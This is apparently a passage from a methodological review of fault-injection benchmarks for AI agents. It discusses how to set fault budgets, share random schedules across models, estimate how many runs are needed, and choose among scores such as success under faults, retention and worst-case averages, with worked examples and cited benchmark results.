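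Other benchmarks contain similar limits without treating them as part of the budget. StressWeb limits runs to 100 steps. On clean sites, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 80 steps, leaving about 20, while o4-mini averaged 49, leaving about 51. A fault that adds 30 steps could therefore end a typical run for Haiku but not for o4-mini. Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls stopped 23 percent of clean runs and 32 percent of runs with a renamed input. Recovery rates under a tight limit partly measure how efficiently the agent was working before the fault.

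### What a budget has to specify

A budget of "three faults per run" is incomplete without the kind and duration of each fault, what message the agent receives and where, and how far apart the faults are. It must also include the number of spare calls, the time limit and any automatic retries, because these determine how much harm a fault does. MCP-Injector, from Iannillo and colleagues, has separate settings for the kind of fault, how long it lasts and which calls it can affect. Its default mix of faults is based on problem reports, so it may not match how often the problems occur in operation or how much harm they do.

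A designer might hope to reduce all this to one number by weighting each fault by its severity, as in the total-intensity budget described earlier. The obvious way to get the weights is to measure how much each kind of fault harms a reference agent. StressWeb's results show how much depends on which agent that is:

| Reference agent | Points lost to random failures | Points lost to announced remapping | Weight of remapping if random failures have weight 1 |
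|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 26.5 | 2.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 6.6 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 5.2 |

These weights apply to whole conditions, but weights for single faults would raise the same problem. With Opus as the reference, remapped controls count as about twice as severe as random failures, and with Haiku, about five times as severe. The human testers lost no points under either condition, so the designer would have to use the testers' extra steps instead. Random failures added 3.3 steps and announced remapping added 0.8, which reverses the order and makes remapping about 0.24 times as severe as random failures.

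None of these choices is neutral. If the reference is one of the models under test, equal budgets do equal harm only to that model. An average over many models would change whenever new models came out. Human testers may be a sensible reference for a website designed for people, but they easily handle some faults that defeat every model. A fixed rule, such as always retrying, is stable and easy to inspect, but under it a refused permission would count as a disaster and a wrong value would go undetected.

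A designer can fix the number of each kind of fault separately, such as two timeouts and one wrong value in every run. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many timeouts do as much harm as one wrong value. The chosen mix will still favour some models over others, but readers can see what the mix is.

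## Should every model face the same random schedule, and how many runs are enough?

Every model should usually face the same random schedule, because luck then has less effect on the difference between their scores. But reusing a seed does not guarantee the same faults, and a single schedule may happen to suit one of the models, so it is better to use several shared schedules. A tester may need from a few hundred to about 1,600 runs per model to reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points.

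### Equal on average or equal in every run

A benchmark can draw a new schedule for every run, using the same probabilities for every model. The models' schedules are then equally hard *in expectation*, meaning on average over a very large number of runs. Alternatively, the benchmark can draw one schedule and replay it for every model, which is meant to make the schedules equally hard in each run.

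Suppose that each run of the Lisbon booking contains one timeout, equally likely at any of the six calls, and that each model makes 12 runs on fresh schedules. On average, two of those runs have a timeout during the flight payment. But each model has an 11 percent chance of getting none and a 13 percent chance of getting four or more. If a model's main weakness is paying twice, this variation could change its score a lot. Over 1,200 runs, the number of payment timeouts averages 200 and usually falls between 175 and 225, so chance affects the score much less.

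### Luck in the schedule and luck in the agent

Scores also vary because agents behave differently from one run to the next. If *R* is the result of a run and ω is its schedule, the variance of *R* on a given task splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(E[R \mid \omega]\big) + E_\omega\big(\mathrm{Var}[R \mid \omega]\big)$$

The first part measures how much the agent's average result changes from one schedule to another. The second measures how much its results still vary when the schedule stays the same. The hasty agent from earlier always fails if the timeout hits one of the two calls it must not repeat, and always passes otherwise, so all of its variance comes from the schedule. If an agent recovers from 70 percent of timeouts wherever they occur, all of its variance comes from the agent itself.

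In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured the two parts for Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Each eligible tool call had a 25 percent chance of a fault. Sakib drew eight schedules for each of 16 tasks and ran the model eight times on each schedule. The schedule accounted for 33 to 38 percent of the variance before the model was trained on the tasks and 44 to 53 percent afterwards. These shares may be higher than in other benchmarks because Sakib chose the mix of faults so that luck would have a noticeable effect.

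An agent's score varies a good deal from run to run even without injected faults. The main evidence comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, in which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each *token*, or piece of text. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. In one combination, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks.

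Runs still varied at a temperature of 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Small rounding differences in the software that runs the model can change a token, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. Trajectories typically diverged within their first 1 percent.

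The size of the swing depends on the agent and the tasks, and Jarmak warns testers to measure it themselves rather than treat 2.2 to 6.0 points as a constant. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 17.3 and 18.7 percent of tasks in each of six runs on a related benchmark. It solved 32.7 percent of the tasks at least once, so many individual results can change between runs even when the average is steady. Results on long tasks can vary more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents work across several business applications, one agent earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another.

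A shared schedule can't remove variation in the model's own output. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) and *ERRAND* (2026) both use seeds to fix the random events in a simulation, and note that the model's output still varies. Seeding the agent too may help, but only partly. In the security tests of *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), a new seed changed 6.7 to 15.1 percent of the verdicts on four agents, and rerunning the same seed changed 1.4 to 6.3 percent.

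### How many runs does sharing save?

Suppose that models A and B each make *n* runs, and that we pair the runs so that both models face the same task and schedule in each pair. The variance of the difference between their average scores is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results in the same pair. If the runs are independent, ρ is 0. If the models tend to succeed and fail together, ρ is positive and the variance shrinks.

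For a pass-or-fail task that a model completes about half the time, σ is 0.5. With 100 runs per model, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points if the runs are independent and 5.0 points if ρ is 0.5. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level would detect a true gap of 5 points only about 11 percent of the time without pairing and 17 percent with it.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of δ, the tester needs about this many runs per model:

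$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B)}{\delta^2}$$

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With σ = 0.5 for both models, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Correlation | Standard error with 100 runs | Runs to detect 10 points | Runs to detect 5 points | Runs to detect 2 points |
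|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 390 | 1,570 | 9,810 |
| 0.25 | 6.1 points | 295 | 1,180 | 7,360 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 195 | 785 | 4,910 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 points | 80 | 315 | 1,960 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. Both models then succeed or both fail in about three-quarters of the 785 pairs, and those pairs don't show which model is better. Only the remaining 200 or so do, and the better model would win about 120 of them and the other model about 80.

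How large is ρ likely to be? If the models' own randomness is independent, sharing the schedule on a given task cannot produce a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\lambda_A \lambda_B}$$

where λ is the share of a model's variance that comes from the schedule. For two models with a share of 0.35, close to what Sakib measured before training, the correlation is at most 0.35. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take at least 1,020 runs per model. Giving both models the same tasks raises the correlation further, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

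Pairing does not always help. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, points out that pairing reduces variance when results on the same seed are positively correlated. In the earlier example, model A coped better with early faults and model B with late ones. If half of the faults strike early, the correlation between the two models' results on a shared schedule is about −0.05, and sharing the schedule increases the variance of the difference by about 5 percent.

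Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for whole runs of their 500 tasks. With the median standard deviation they observed, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 full runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 5-point improvement takes 2 full runs, or 1,000 attempts, compared with 1,570 in the table. This is mainly because every full run uses the same 500 tasks, so differences in task difficulty do not add to the variation between runs. The result therefore applies only to those 500 tasks, and another set might give a different gap.

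Repeating the same tasks also cannot make up for having too few of them. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested ways of dividing tax work among agents on 40 cases, with five repeats of each in the main comparison. A single agent with a matched text budget scored 6.5 points below the best arrangement, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Santos calculated the intervals by resampling whole cases, because repeated attempts at the same case are not independent.

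### Why the same seed can produce different faults

The calculations above assume that both models face the same schedule, but giving them the same seed does not ensure this. If one agent makes an extra call, that call may use up a random number, and from then on the same numbers apply to different events in the two runs.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. Suppose a researcher compares an unvaccinated population with one that receives a placebo vaccine. The two epidemics should be identical. But the program draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so later people and events receive different numbers. The simulated epidemics then diverge even though they have the same seed.

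The same can happen in the Lisbon booking. Suppose the fault is due at call four, and one agent searches for flights twice before it places the hold. Its fourth call is the hotel search, while the other agent's is the flight payment. Both agents get one timeout, but only the second risks paying twice.

Designers can limit the damage by changing how the injector chooses its random numbers:

| Method | What the seed fixes | Effect of one extra flight search |
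|---|---|---|
| One running stream for the whole benchmark | The order of the random numbers | Any later event may change |
| A number for each step | Which call numbers fail | Call four still fails, but it is now the hotel search |
| A stream for each component | The sequence of outcomes for each tool | Later flight searches may change, but the payment still fails |
| A number for each event | The outcome of each attempt at each action | The first attempt to pay for the flight still fails |

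*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a separate random number generator for each component of its simulator. An agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days and can pay for market research to discover new groups of customers. With the same seed, it always discovers these groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere in the business. If the components shared one generator, an agent that spent more on advertising might have found different customers simply because the simulator had used more random numbers.

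Separate generators do not help if the agents use the same component differently. If one agent looks up two hotels and another looks up only the second, the second hotel gets the generator's second number in the first agent's run and its first number in the other agent's run. Designers can use narrower components, but Buffalo and colleagues note that this requires anticipating every way two runs might diverge. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* offers a partial refinement.

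The 2025 paper derives separate seeds from one master seed for each component and for each round of a test, so an extra draw in one round does not change the random numbers in the next.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event. For an injector, this might look like:

```
for each tool call the agent makes:
    key = (tool, item, how many times the agent has tried this)
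    u = number between 0 and 1 calculated from seed and key
    if u < p:
        inject a fault
```

Sakib uses this kind of key. The agent's second attempt to refund a particular order gets the same number whether it comes at call five or call twelve. The key excludes free text, so an agent cannot get a new number by rewording a request.

Even this method only aligns events that occur in both runs. If one agent never fetches the itinerary, a fault on that call affects only the other agent. Earlier actions can also change what a fault does, for example when one agent is still waiting out a rate limit that the other never triggered. And if two agents book with different airlines, their payments have different keys. ToolMaze avoids this last problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several interchangeable tools the agent calls first.

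### One planned interruption for each task

A designer can also write out the whole schedule before any model starts. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this in OSWorld-Noisy, which interrupts agents while they operate a desktop computer. A notification might appear, or another window might cover the one the agent is using. The agent can always recover within a few actions.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 153 programs that generate interruptions and kept 24 of them out of training. Each of the 300 evaluation tasks has exactly one interruption from those 24 programs, at a time set in advance, and every model gets the same interruption on a given task. They call this using common random numbers and conclude that differences between models cannot come from random variation in how hard the interruptions are.

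When every model faces the same random schedule, no model can draw an easier set of interruptions, but their effects can still differ. When an interruption arrives, one agent may be typing in the document while another is still looking for it, and an agent that has already finished will miss the interruption. Rerunning the benchmark repeats the same interruptions, so it can't show whether a different set would change the ranking. With 300 tasks, however, a lucky interruption on one task has little effect on the total.

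The number of tasks also limits how small a difference the benchmark can detect. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their agent on clean desktops and another on noisy ones. On OSWorld-Noisy, the two versions scored 28.3 and 29.0 percent, a difference of two tasks. A task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so an agent that completes an interrupted task one time in four would still have a 90 percent chance of getting credit.

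### Injecting the cause instead of the error

Giving every system the same list of errors may not be a fair test if the systems use different tools. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) gave one model several interfaces for configuring an emulated computer network. They ranged from a basic one, where the model typed raw commands on individual devices, to an advanced one, where it described the service it wanted and software made the changes, checked them and undid them if something went wrong.

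Bracciale and colleagues inject faults below all the interfaces, by dropping data, cutting a link or freezing a device, and replay the same seed for each interface. Any half-finished change is therefore a result of the test rather than a fault the injector chose. They decided against making an operation fail with probability *p* because one operation in the advanced interface does the work of many raw commands, and the interface exists partly to handle failures among them. Making the whole operation fail would bypass that protection.

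The same reasoning applies to models that run in different scaffolds. An injector that disrupts the network tests the model and the scaffold together, because the scaffold may retry the call before the model sees an error. Putting the error message directly into the conversation bypasses those retries, so it comes closer to testing the model alone.

The results show how little a small paired test can establish. On one task without injected faults, the raw-command agent failed all six runs and the agent with the advanced interface passed all six. Bracciale and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which one system passed and the other failed. If the two interfaces were equally good, each such pair would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of six pairs all going the same way is:

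$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 0.031$$

The advanced interface passed all four runs under injected faults, and the raw commands failed all four. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so no result could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

Bracciale and colleagues also call the gap under faults confounded. The model with raw commands had to inspect the damaged network to decide what to do next. The advanced interface did not depend on those inspections, and it sent its instructions through a separate channel that the faults did not touch. The same seed and the same broken links therefore hindered the model with raw commands much more.

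Measuring rare failures takes even more runs. None of the agents damaged another customer's service, but if a tester sees no failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). After 20 runs without damage, the true damage rate could therefore still be about 15 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take around 300 runs without damage.

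### One shared schedule or several?

Replaying one schedule many times gives a precise answer for that schedule, which may be the wrong answer overall. Suppose a tester draws *S* schedules for a task and runs each model *M* times on every one. The variance of the difference between the models' average scores is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{v_A + v_B}{SM}$$

where τ² is the variance of the true gap between the models from one schedule to another, and *v* is the variance of a model's results when the schedule stays the same. More runs on the same schedules shrink only the second term. More schedules shrink both.

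Take models A and B again, with each fault equally likely to strike early or late. A leads by 30 points after an early fault and B leads by 20 after a late one, so A is 5 points better on average. With 100 runs per model, the standard error depends on how the tester divides them:

| Shared schedules | Runs per model on each | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25.8 points |
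| 4 | 25 | 14.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 6.8 points |

The first row is worse than it looks because the tester can't see the 25.8 points. If the one schedule has an early fault, the tester will see A lead by about 30 points and calculate a standard error of only 5.7 points from the 100 runs, so the lead will look conclusive. If it has a late fault, B will appear to lead by about 20 points, which will also look conclusive.

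This danger is greatest when the whole benchmark is one long simulation with one set of random events. It is smaller when each of several hundred tasks has its own schedule, as in OSWorld-Noisy, because the total averages over hundreds of draws. But if every schedule has its fault near the start, adding tasks will not remove the advantage of a model that handles early faults well.

Sharing one schedule also makes each model's own average less certain. Sakib gives a formula for how many independent runs *G* runs on one schedule are worth:

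$$\frac{G}{1 + (G-1)\lambda}$$

If the schedule accounts for 35 percent of the variance, eight runs on one schedule give as precise an estimate of the model's average score as 2.3 runs on separate schedules. A tester who only wants to know how well one model performs should therefore use a new schedule for each run.

A sensible compromise for comparing models is to test them all on the same set of several schedules per task. Sakib's main tests use 200 tasks with four schedules each, and every model gets the same 800 combinations. Sakib keeps the four runs of a task together when calculating confidence intervals, for the same reason that Santos resamples whole cases. Using several schedules also lets a tester report each model's worst result across seeds.

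If the number of runs is fixed, adding tasks may be better than running the same tasks under more schedules. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* that spreading runs over more tasks, with fewer attempts at each, can give the most precise estimate of an average score. The tester still needs some repeats, because with only one run per schedule, they can't tell how much of the variation comes from the schedule and how much from the agent.

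Testers often have to give up these repeats to save money. The plan for *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of agents that must act on incomplete information, was to run the model three times on each of 300 shared seeds per environment. The main comparison used one run on each of 40 seeds, which still allows a paired comparison but cannot separate variation due to the schedule from variation due to the agent. Repeating runs on a small random selection of the schedules would be a cheaper way to separate them. If most of the variation comes from the schedule, the tester should share schedules and draw more of them. If most of it comes from the agent, sharing schedules will save few runs, and the tester will need a larger sample.

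## Which score should rank the models?

If the injected faults resemble those in real use, models should usually be ranked by their success under faults, because it measures how much work they still get done. Retention and the drop from clean runs compare each model's performance under faults with its own performance without them. Both can help a developer find weaknesses, but either can rank a model first even if it completes fewer tasks under faults than another model.

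### More tasks solved or less ground lost

Suppose that model A completes 90 percent of tasks in clean runs and 63 percent under faults, while model B completes 50 percent and 40 percent. If *C* is the success rate in clean runs and *F* is the success rate under faults, the two models compare as follows:

| Score | Calculation | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success under faults | *F* | 63% | 40% | A |
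| Drop | *C* − *F* | 27 points | 10 points | B |
| Retention | *F* / *C* | 70% | 80% | B |

A is the better choice for anyone who needs the tasks done, because it completes 23 more out of every hundred. B's drop is smaller partly because B completes fewer clean runs. A model that completes 5 percent of clean runs can't drop by more than 5 points, and a model that never completes anything has a drop of zero.

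Retention corrects for this by dividing by the clean score. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) report each model's loss as a share of its clean score for the same reason. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with 12 altered versions of every task. The alterations are errors, omissions or distractions in what the agent reads, such as its instructions or tool descriptions, rather than timed faults, but the same scores apply.

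On APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law, Kimi-K3's score fell from 40.0 to 39.0. It had the highest retention of the ten models but ranked eighth in success on the altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had slightly lower retention but scored 80.3 on the altered tasks. On Toolathlon, where agents work across several software applications, Qwen3.8-Max had the third-smallest drop (4.9 points) but the third-largest relative loss (41 percent).

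The three scores can disagree only when the models' clean scores differ. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks. On the altered tasks, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen scored 36.4, so Hunyuan was ahead on every measure.

### Each model keeps a share of different tasks

Dividing by the clean score doesn't make retention a fair comparison, because the models may have solved different tasks in the clean runs. Suppose that A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and A's 90 clean successes include all 50 of B's:

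| Tasks | A, clean | A, faults | B, clean | B, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier tasks | 50 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 harder tasks | 40 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hardest tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 63 | 50 | 40 |

On the 50 tasks that both models can solve, A retains 90 percent of its successes and B retains 80 percent. A's overall retention is lower only because it also solves 40 harder tasks in clean runs and loses more than half of them under faults. Those tasks don't lower B's retention because B never solved them.

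Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in their own benchmark, *MAGMA-Bench*. Their agents direct one to three simulated robots through jobs such as sorting, laundry and deliveries. Each of the 99 tasks has a clean version and one to four disturbed versions. In the disturbed versions, the user changes the instructions or interrupts one job with another, the robots' actions fail, or several of these happen together.

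They measure retention task by task, as the share of an agent's clean successes that it repeats in the disturbed version:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{tasks solved in both versions}}{\text{tasks solved in the clean version}}$$

CR can differ from the ratio of the two success rates, because new successes offset losses in the ratio. If B solves 40 tasks under faults, 36 of which it also solved in clean runs and 4 of which it had failed, the ratio is 0.80 but CR is 0.72.

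CR has the opposite problem, because an inconsistent agent loses some successes even without faults. An agent with a 50 percent chance of solving each task will, on average, repeat half of its successes in a second clean run, for a CR of 0.5, while an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks will score 1. A tester therefore needs a second set of clean runs to know how much of the loss comes from the faults.

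Bernat and colleagues used 215 runs to compare several models, including GPT-6.1-SOL, Gemini Robotics ER 2 and a small Qwen model they had trained on similar tasks. Under interruptions, the small model retained a larger share of its clean successes than either frontier model, but it completed fewer tasks than GPT-6.1-SOL.

A separate comparison suggests how much the models' clean successes differed. Qwen solved 23 of 34 clean tasks with one robot, and GPT-6.1-SOL solved 25. On the 35 clean tasks with several robots, Qwen solved only 4 and GPT-6.1-SOL solved 26. Tasks with several robots made up about 15 percent of Qwen's clean successes and about half of GPT-6.1-SOL's.

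Qwen also handled interruptions badly on those tasks. With several robots, it wrongly reassigned or cancelled a robot in 22 of 27 decisions after an interruption, and it finished none of the 12 jobs it should have resumed. GPT-6.1-SOL finished 12 of 21 such jobs. Qwen's high retention doesn't reflect this weakness because the calculation excludes most tasks with several robots.

A tester can reduce the problem by comparing retention only on tasks that both models solve in clean runs. That comparison leaves out tasks that only the stronger model can solve, so it can't replace success under faults.

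### A ratio of two uncertain numbers

Retention is also noisier than success under faults, because it combines two estimates. If a model makes *n* independent runs in each condition, the standard error of its retention *R* is approximately:

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx R\sqrt{\frac{1-F}{nF} + \frac{1-C}{nC}}$$

For A and B, the three scores need very different numbers of runs to detect the gap between the models:

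| Score | Gap between A and B | Standard error with 100 runs per condition | Runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under faults | 23 points | 6.9 points | 70 |
| Drop | 17 points | 9.0 points | 220 |
| Retention | 10 points | 13.9 points | 1,520 |

With 100 runs, the tester can be confident that A solves more tasks under faults, but B's lead in retention is smaller than its standard error. Measuring the drop or retention also requires clean runs, which doubles the number of runs. Pairing runs by task and schedule would usually lower the standard errors, but retention would still be a ratio of two uncertain quantities.

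The relative loss is noisiest when the clean score is low. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max scored 12.0 percent on the clean Toolathlon tasks, equivalent to 3 out of 25. It scored 7.1 percent on the altered tasks, a relative loss of 41 percent. If it had solved one fewer clean task, its loss would have been 11 percent, the smallest of the ten models. If it had solved one more, its loss would have been 56 percent, tied for the largest.

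### When most scores are close to 1

Rabanser and colleagues, whose team is at Princeton University, use retention as their measure of *fault robustness*, but they cap it at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\; 1\right)$$

Acc₀ is accuracy in clean runs, and Acc_fault is accuracy in runs with faults. The ratio is meant to measure reliability separately from raw ability.

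The cap means noise can only lower a score. Suppose faults have no effect on any model, and the uncapped ratio has a standard error of 0.05. About half the models will score exactly 1, the rest will score lower, and the average will be 0.98. A reader might then conclude that the models below 1 are less robust, even though the difference is due to chance.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for 15 agents on two benchmarks. Eight of the agents have a fault robustness of 1.00, twelve have at least 0.95, and the lowest has 0.81. The scores have little to do with how many tasks an agent solves, as four of the agents show:

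| Clean accuracy | Fault robustness | Approximate accuracy under faults |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 79.0% | 0.95 | 75% |
| 46.7% | 0.81 | 38% |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 17% |

The last column multiplies the other two, so it is only approximate when the results come from two benchmarks. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy has a better fault score than the agent with 79.0 percent, but it would complete less than a quarter as many tasks under faults.

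A test has a *ceiling effect* when most models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This column may identify a few agents that lose a noticeable share of their accuracy, such as those at 0.81 and 0.88, but it is a poor basis for ranking the twelve between 0.95 and 1.00. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, an older page covering a single benchmark, shows a similar pattern. Six of its 13 agents score 1.00, six score between 0.95 and 0.98, and one scores 0.86.

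The tracker mentions ceiling effects, and the test may also have been too easy. If the injector clears most faults before the agent sees them, as the paper's pseudocode implies, an agent that failed every run with a visible fault would still score about 0.81 on ten-call tasks.

Fault robustness also has little influence on the tracker's overall reliability score. It makes up a third of the robustness score, which makes up a third of the total, so the gap between the lowest fault robustness score (0.81) and the highest (1.00) changes the total by only about 0.02. The tracker's scores for robustness to reworded instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96, so they separate the agents more.

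A test can also be so hard that most models score near zero, which is a *floor effect*. ToolMaze came close to this when it returned wrong data without a warning, so a weaker model had little room to score below Claude or Gemini. Designers can avoid both problems by testing several fault rates and checking that at least one separates the models' scores. Retention is undefined for a model that scores zero in clean runs, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

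### Recovery among the runs that met a fault

Retention can also be high because a model encountered few faults. A tester can measure how well the model handles faults when they occur by calculating its *recovery rate given exposure*, which is the success rate among runs with at least one fault.

Suppose that A makes more calls than B, so A meets a fault in 90 percent of its runs and B in 40 percent. If runs without a fault succeed as often as clean runs, the success rate under the schedule is:

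$$F = (1-e)\,C + e\,r$$

where *e* is the share of runs that meet a fault and *r* is the success rate in those runs. Solving for *r* gives:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that meet a fault | 90% | 40% |
| Success in those runs | 60% | 25% |
| That success as a share of clean success | 67% | 50% |

A handles faults better by either measure. B has the higher overall retention only because most of its runs had no injected faults.

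However, the recovery rate, like any score that leaves out zero-exposure runs, covers a different set of runs for each agent. Even MAGMA-Bench's fixed fault schedule doesn't prevent this, because a fault occurs only if the agent reaches the right stage and uses a matching robot skill. The main ranking should therefore still use success across all runs.

### The worst runs

An average score can hide occasional complete failures. An agent that always does 93 percent of a job has about the same average as one that usually does all of it but fails completely one time in 14. A company that sends out the results without checking them may strongly prefer the first agent.

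Zhang and colleagues examined this in ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark. Each model did all the work itself on five tasks, with ten seeds per task. The tasks covered duplicated records, refused requests, server errors, pages that changed between requests, and a mixture of faults. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and an agent scored 1 only if it submitted every true record and nothing else.

Besides the mean, they calculated the average of the worst fifth of runs, which in finance is called *conditional value at risk*. If a model's *n* scores in order from worst to best are *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and *k* is a fifth of *n*, the statistic is:

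$$\text{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i$$

With 50 runs, this is the average of the ten lowest scores. GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost level on the mean but not on the other statistics:

| Score | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.000 | 0.787 |
| Runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

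A tester could rank either model first. GPT-5 had more excellent runs, and Haiku had no disastrous ones.

However, Haiku's lead of 0.079 over GPT-5 in the worst fifth of runs comes from a single run. GPT-5's ten lowest scores are one zero, on the task with mixed faults, and nine scores of 0.80. Three of its other runs on that task scored 0.81. If the failed run had also scored 0.81, GPT-5's average for the worst fifth would have been 0.801, slightly higher than Haiku's. GPT-5 also ran with its provider's default randomness, because the service rejected the temperature setting of 0 that Haiku used.

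The statistic also mixes bad luck with hard tasks. Haiku's ten lowest scores all come from its ten runs on the task with changing pages, nine of which scored 0.80. The average of its worst fifth therefore measures how it usually does on its hardest task. To isolate luck, a tester could average the worst fifth of the runs on each task separately, but with ten seeds that leaves only two runs per task.

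A minimum over ten seeds is even less stable. The table shows how often a tester would see no complete failure at all, for agents with different true failure rates:

| True rate of complete failure | No failure in 10 runs | No failure in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | Less than 0.1% |

Suppose two testers each run ten seeds of the same agent, which fails completely in 5 percent of runs. There is a 48 percent chance that one of them will report a worst score of zero and the other will not. The worst score also can't rise as runs are added, so a model with more runs is at a disadvantage. GPT-5's one complete failure in 50 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 11 percent. Haiku had no complete failures, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 6 percent.

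More runs can show whether a bad result is a real weakness. GPT-4o solved the task with duplicated records in 4 of 10 runs and scored zero in the rest. Zhang and colleagues then ran the model 30 times and read the transcripts. It solved the task 14 times, so the failures were not due to chance.

The low score came from requests for a page that didn't exist, not from the duplicated records. In every run, GPT-4o began by asking for page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request with the same "retry" signal that it used for temporary faults. In the 14 successful runs, the agent tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the 16 failed runs, it repeated the same request up to nine times and then submitted an empty file. Whenever it obtained the records, it removed the duplicates perfectly. The low score therefore reflects a real problem with error recovery, but the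 agent was failing to recover from its own mistake, not from an injected fault.

### The same outcome with different evidence

None of these scores measures whether an agent had a chance to notice the fault. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a flight, and the airline's tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. In one run, the agent tells the user the flight has changed and only afterwards looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first and still tells the user the flight has changed. Both runs contain the same fault and the same false claim, but the agent ignored evidence against the claim only in the second.

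*SSCBench* measures how often this difference arises. It uses the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and adds four kinds of fault, with 30 cases each: an earlier return date for a flight, a changed payment type, a changed option on an ordered item, and a report of an update that never happened. In every case, the agent can discover the truth before it uses the false information. Five models were tested on these faults in 1,191 runs, and each model attempted a case only after it had solved the version without the fault.

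The researchers recorded whether the agent *adopted* the fault, meaning it acted on the false information or repeated it as true. They also recorded whether the agent received contrary evidence before it first used the affected fact. For false dates and payment types, the evidence was in the same response as the error, so the agent always received it in time. The agents still adopted the false date in all 149 runs and the false payment type in 89 of 150.

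For the missing update, the agent had to look up the reservation to find the evidence, and the models differed greatly in when they did this:

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
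| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the fault in one of its 29 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted it in all 30. The measured difference is that Luna looked up the reservation before relying on it. A recovery score would put Luna far ahead, and a user would be right to prefer it for this task. But the result doesn't show that DeepSeek handles contradictory evidence badly, because DeepSeek never received any.

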